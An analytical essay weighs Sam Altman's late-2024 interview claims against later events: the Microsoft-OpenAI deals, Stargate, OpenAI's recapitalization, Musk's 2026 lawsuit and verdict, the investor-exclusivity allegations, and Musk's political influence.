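Altman's statement "I don't think we're disentangling" was accurate about the companies' financial ties, as Microsoft became one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It was less accurate about Microsoft's exclusive rights, which the company gave up one after another. Altman's claim that both sides had benefited seems right. Microsoft's corporate development chief, Michael Wetter, testified that the company's spending related to OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by June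 2026, compared with about $9.5 billion in direct revenue through March 2025. The stake Microsoft received in October 2025 was worth about $135 billion.

### Data centers and Stargate

Sorkin also asked whether OpenAI needed to build its own computing capacity. Altman said OpenAI had to secure enough reliable computing power, but "we certainly don't need to have OpenAI get really good at building" massive data centers. According to Video Highlight, he recalled startups that had to build their own hardware and was grateful that cloud services now let a company concentrate on research.

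In January 2025, the month after the interview, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers across the United States, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech*. Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). By October 2025, OpenAI's partners in the buildout included the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the memory maker Samsung and the data center operator Oracle, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Oracle had been supplying OpenAI with computers since a deal of roughly $10 billion in June 2024, which required Microsoft to grant an exception to its contract.

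Taken literally, Altman's remark is compatible with Stargate, because OpenAI relies on partners for the chips, the memory and much of the construction. He also told Sorkin that OpenAI had "some very crazy ideas about things we'd like to build". But his comparison with a startup renting servers was misleading about the scale. An ordinary startup rents machines that already exist, whereas suppliers have to build new capacity to fill OpenAI's orders, so the company has to plan sites, power and financing years ahead. Six days after the October 2025 agreement, it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which brought its new commitments to Microsoft and Amazon alone to $288 billion.

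### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Altman said OpenAI turned toward profit because it needed money. According to Video Highlight's outline, OpenAI's researchers began by writing papers with no idea where revenue would come from. After the success of GPT-1, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, they saw that they needed far more capital, and Musk had stopped funding the nonprofit, so they set up the capped-profit company.

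Emails from the trial support the reason Altman gave but suggest a different order of events. In July 2017, Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit business in 2018. He and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought that a single data center might cost $100 million. By August 2017, Musk's money manager was already holding back a quarterly donation of $5 million, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI's leaders were thus considering a commercial arm before they had a successful language model, since GPT-1 did not come out until June 2018.

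Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* explains that the structure OpenAI chose in 2019 let early investors earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that July that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her point was fair for any ordinary level of success, but the cap would matter if OpenAI became extremely profitable, as its founders expected AGI to make it.

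On stage, Altman described a public benefit corporation owned by the nonprofit as one option under discussion. Such a company can pursue profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. About three weeks later, on 27 December 2024, OpenAI set out a plan for a public benefit corporation. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, described it as a more conventional corporation with a nonprofit arm alongside. Under the plan, the nonprofit would no longer have been in charge. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, lists the nonprofit's control of the business, the caps on returns, and managers' legal duty to put safety before profit as what was at stake.

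OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after a little over four months, under pressure from regulators and critics, as Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025) recounts. It announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write an open letter against the restructuring, thought the concession "largely meaningless". In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, he argued that conversion to a public benefit corporation would by itself greatly weaken the nonprofit's ability to direct the business toward its mission.

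OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval. The 2019 investment gave limited partners a vote on changes to the company's structure in proportion to the money they had put in, and Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the total. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim on profits for ordinary shares, so a lower valuation would have given it a larger stake in the company.

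Microsoft and OpenAI settled on a 32.5 percent stake for Microsoft. New investment reduced this to about 27 percent by the time the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, at an implied valuation of $500 billion. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent. Employees and other investors own the rest. The agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and the foundation gave up its claim to all returns above the caps in exchange for its shares.

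The foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and dismiss directors, so it does not need a majority of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, made this one of their conditions for letting the restructuring go ahead. They also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

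Whitmer viewed these terms more favorably than the May announcement. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, he called the December 2024 proposal "flagrant misappropriation". He said the attorneys general had won major concessions, including the addition of the nonprofit's original mission to the company's charter, but he still considered the outcome a "poignant loss" for the public because the nonprofit had given up exclusive control over AGI. Both judgments are reasonable, since the mission still comes first on safety, at least on paper, but directors may now weigh it against profit on other questions, such as prices or how widely to share the technology.

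The foundation also needs staff to use its powers. Without them, it would struggle to question the decisions of a business that had more than $20 billion in revenue in 2025. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March of that year. He is an outsider to OpenAI, so his testimony is not conclusive, but he had followed the company closely for a decade.

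### Altman's equity

Altman had no shares in OpenAI, whose restructuring he was defending. "Look, it is weird that I didn't get equity," he told Sorkin. He said he had not wanted any, but if he could go back he would have taken "just some little bit, just to never have to answer this question". According to Video Highlight's outline, he added that a stake might have made it easier to raise money, because investors expect a chief executive to have one.

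Altman received no shares in the recapitalization, though it was an obvious opportunity to give him some. It is unclear whether OpenAI has granted him any since. His lack of a stake made it harder to accuse him of restructuring the company to enrich himself, but he still stood to gain influence from a larger OpenAI.

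## Elon Musk as rival, plaintiff and political insider

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years and left its board in February 2018. Sorkin asked Altman about Musk as a competitor, a plaintiff and an adviser to President-elect Trump. He also asked about an accusation in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had kept its investors from funding rivals.

### The break between Altman and Musk

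Altman told Sorkin that he felt "tremendously sad" about his relationship with Musk. He said he had grown up with Musk "as like a mega-hero", and Keegan quotes him as saying, "I'm still glad he exists." According to Video Highlight's outline, he was grateful to Musk for encouraging people in technology to think ambitiously. But he attributed the lawsuit to business rivalry, saying, "He's a competitor and we're doing well." He expected Musk's company, xAI, to be "a really serious competitor" and admired how quickly it had built Colossus, a computing cluster with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

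Altman blamed OpenAI's turn toward profit on the loss of Musk's funding. Musk did cut off the money, but Altman left out the condition Musk had set. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court filings, quotes an email from Musk to Altman and Brockman dated 20 September 2017. Musk told them either to do something on their own or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would pay nothing more "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

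That November, Brockman assured Musk that he was committed to the nonprofit. Afterwards he wrote in his private notes that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they turned it into a business three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk had withheld his money because he suspected that the others wanted to start a company, and losing it made a commercial arm more urgent.

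Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's co-founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control of the organisation when he died. He recalled Musk answering along the lines of "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI also says that Musk offered to take it over in 2018 and left when the others refused, according to Fortune (2025). Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit, but they would explain why his co-founders did not simply accept his terms.

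### The lawsuit before the trial

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew that suit and filed a new one in federal court in August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had won his donations by promising a nonprofit that would put people ahead of profit, then used the money to build a commercial business. By November he had added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant, and the complaint contained 26 claims.

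Shortly before the interview, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the court decides the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists four things he wanted to stop OpenAI from doing: converting to a for-profit company, discouraging investment in its competitors, benefiting from sensitive information shared through board members with ties to Microsoft, and doing business with companies in which the defendants had a material financial interest.

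To get such an order, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win the case and that waiting for the verdict would do him irreparable harm. On 4 March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had not met this standard. But she called his central claim a "toss-up", according to Varona (2025) in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the charitable purpose he gave it for. The judge also offered to hold a trial that autumn because of the public interest at stake, Fortune (2025) reported.

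In February 2025, while the request was pending, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected it, and in counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) called it a "sham bid" and part of a campaign to harm the company. The bid was hard to reconcile with Musk's lawsuit, which argued that OpenAI held those assets for charity. It can be defended as a way to set a minimum for the compensation that OpenAI was then planning to give the nonprofit in exchange for control. The stake that the nonprofit received in October 2025 was worth about $130 billion at that month's valuation, well above Musk's offer.

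In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the main claims without a trial. She found genuine disputes over whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI's leaders had misled Musk, and whether he had sued in time.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman as an officer and director. He also asked for $150 billion, to be paid to a charitable trust. His expert witness had calculated that between $78.8 billion and $134.5 billion of OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains could fairly be credited to Musk's contributions; the lower figure is about 2,000 times what he gave.

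The defendants argued that Musk had waited too long, that he had done the same things he accused them of, and that he was really suing to help xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* recounts. Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets became a liability in the first week, when his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which allowed OpenAI to question him about the offer, according to Atkins's *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (2026).

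Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to a list of investments shown in court and reported in The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with those companies. He had told Sorkin that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he could still have had a financial interest in its decisions through these companies.

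On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disregarded its finding, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. The claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust also failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI, according to Local News Matters.

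Musk had three years to sue, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). In such cases the period generally starts when the plaintiff knows, or reasonably should know, about the alleged conduct. Musk filed his complaint in August 2024, and three years earlier was August 2021, more than two years after OpenAI created its capped-profit company.

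The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Once a claim is found to have come too late, the court does not need to decide whether it was true. The finding is therefore compatible with both Musk's version, in which OpenAI broke a binding promise and he was slow to object, and OpenAI's, in which it never made a binding promise. Brockman's notes show that he doubted the assurances he was giving Musk, but those doubts do not prove that the donations came with a legally enforceable condition.

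Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". In the same post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". This was an odd argument against the verdict, which was itself about timing. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would struggle on appeal, because the date on which time ran out is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal.

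### The cases that remain

The verdict did not resolve Musk's antitrust claims, which Gonzalez Rogers had put off to a possible second phase. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, report that she issued an order in July 2026 that could allow the claims to proceed, though she has been sceptical of them. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the first trial had made them harder to prove, because witnesses had spent so much time describing how fiercely AI companies compete. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk are also on hold until the second phase.

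Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI. In September 2025 xAI accused it of stealing trade secrets. A judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk's companies also brought an antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI. They resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026 but are still pursuing OpenAI, according to Katz's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026).

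Two of these suits concern only commercial rivalry, which supports Altman's view that Musk was fighting a competitor in court. The suits have little bearing on the charity claim, because a competitor can still have a sound case.

### Whether OpenAI kept investors from funding rivals

Sorkin also asked about the allegation that OpenAI had tried to cut off money to its competitors. According to Video Highlight's outline, Altman answered that OpenAI's investors were free to fund a rival but might then lose their information rights, which entitle an investor to confidential details about a company's business.

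The allegation came from press reports about OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Tong, Cai and Hu reported for Reuters that OpenAI had asked investors not to fund five companies: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. The first three were building large language models, and the other two made AI search products. According to Windows Central, a source told the Financial Times that OpenAI offered investors a share of the round but wanted them involved in a way that meant "you can’t commit to our competitors". But a person with direct knowledge of the request told The Information that it was not contractual and that investors who ignored it would not be punished.

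Altman later repeated what he had said on stage in a sworn declaration to the court, calling it "false" that investors could put money into OpenAI only if they agreed not to invest in its competitors. He said certain investors who were to receive continuing access to confidential information were told they would lose it if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. He called the restriction standard in the industry and said it protected OpenAI's secrets.

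In her March 2025 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight to the three newspaper articles that Musk and xAI mainly relied on, which she treated as hearsay. They had no sworn statement from any investor confirming the condition. She disregarded a late statement by xAI's finance chief that an investor in OpenAI had refused to fund xAI because of the condition. OpenAI had offered a plausible business reason for wanting investors' loyalty, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors. She took no position on what OpenAI had told its investors.

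Further evidence came from a court exhibit, a message to Brockman reposted in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. In it, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and that "only a select few companies ever get to do that". The message discusses a board member who had co-founded the AI startup Inflection, presumably Reid Hoffman. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, so Altman probably wrote the message well before the 2024 round.

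A soft promise differs from a condition of investment, so the message does not contradict Altman's declaration. But it fits the reports that OpenAI asked investors to stay away from rivals. According to Video Highlight's summary of his answer to Sorkin, Altman did not mention any such request. Investors competing for a place in an oversubscribed round might well comply with a request even if nobody could enforce it. Altman's distinction therefore accurately describes investors' rights but does not fully describe the pressure on them. That pressure did not stop xAI from raising money, and whether it broke antitrust law is still undecided.

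### The prediction about political power

Trump had chosen Musk to help lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body meant to cut federal spending and regulation. Sorkin cited a Wall Street Journal article suggesting that Altman and other technology executives were worried about Musk's closeness to Trump, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO 'not that worried' about Elon Musk's relationship with Trump*. Altman said he was "not that worried". He believed "pretty strongly" that Musk would do the right thing, and said it would be "profoundly un-American" to use political power "to hurt your competitors and advantage your own businesses". He said, "I don’t think people would tolerate that. I don’t think Elon would do it." Quartz reported that Altman thought so because such conduct would go against Musk's values, though he said there were "lots of things not to like about"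 him.

The Associated Press report published by Fortune relayed this answer without judgment and included Altman's caveat that he "may turn out to be wrong". Morrow, at CNN, was openly doubtful and wrote that Altman had responded "quaintly". Altman had reason to sound confident whatever he thought, because publicly accusing Musk would have risked antagonising the new administration.

Their truce ended in January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate data center project at the White House and Musk claimed on X that its backers did not have the money. Altman called him "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time", then wrote that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies. He hoped that "in your new role" Musk would mostly put the country first. Seven weeks after the interview, Altman was publicly raising the conflict of interest he had played down on stage.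 But Musk did not use government power to criticize the project, and Stargate went ahead.

The most direct test of the prediction came that May, when OpenAI and its partners needed the Trump administration's approval for a large data center planned in the United Arab Emirates. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk tried to block the project. He reportedly told officials at G42, the Emirati company involved, that Trump would not approve it unless it included xAI. The administration reviewed the terms and let the project proceed without xAI.

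If the report is accurate, Musk tried to use his standing with the president to hurt a competitor and help his own company, and Altman was wrong about him. The attempt failed, which fits Altman's belief that people would not tolerate such conduct. But the failure is weak evidence for that belief, because the administration wanted the Emirati deal for its own reasons and might have approved it without objecting to what Musk did. Musk left the government at the end of May and fell out publicly with Trump within days, so there was little further chance to test Altman's prediction while Musk's influence was greatest.

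OpenAI came under political pressure again during the trial. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman how the company prevented conflicts of interest, citing the allegation that it had "abandoned its charitable goals". Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its expected stock market listing. Both requests concerned subjects Musk's lawyers were raising in court. No public evidence shows that he arranged either, and news coverage of Altman's investments is enough to explain them.

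In June 2026 the administration took the harshest federal action of this period against an American AI developer, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to conversations between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than to Musk, as Keegan reports. Amazon's researchers had got around some of one model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so this was not simply a company attacking a competitor. But the order shows how much damage the government can do to an AI company at short notice, and why Sorkin's question about Musk was reasonable.
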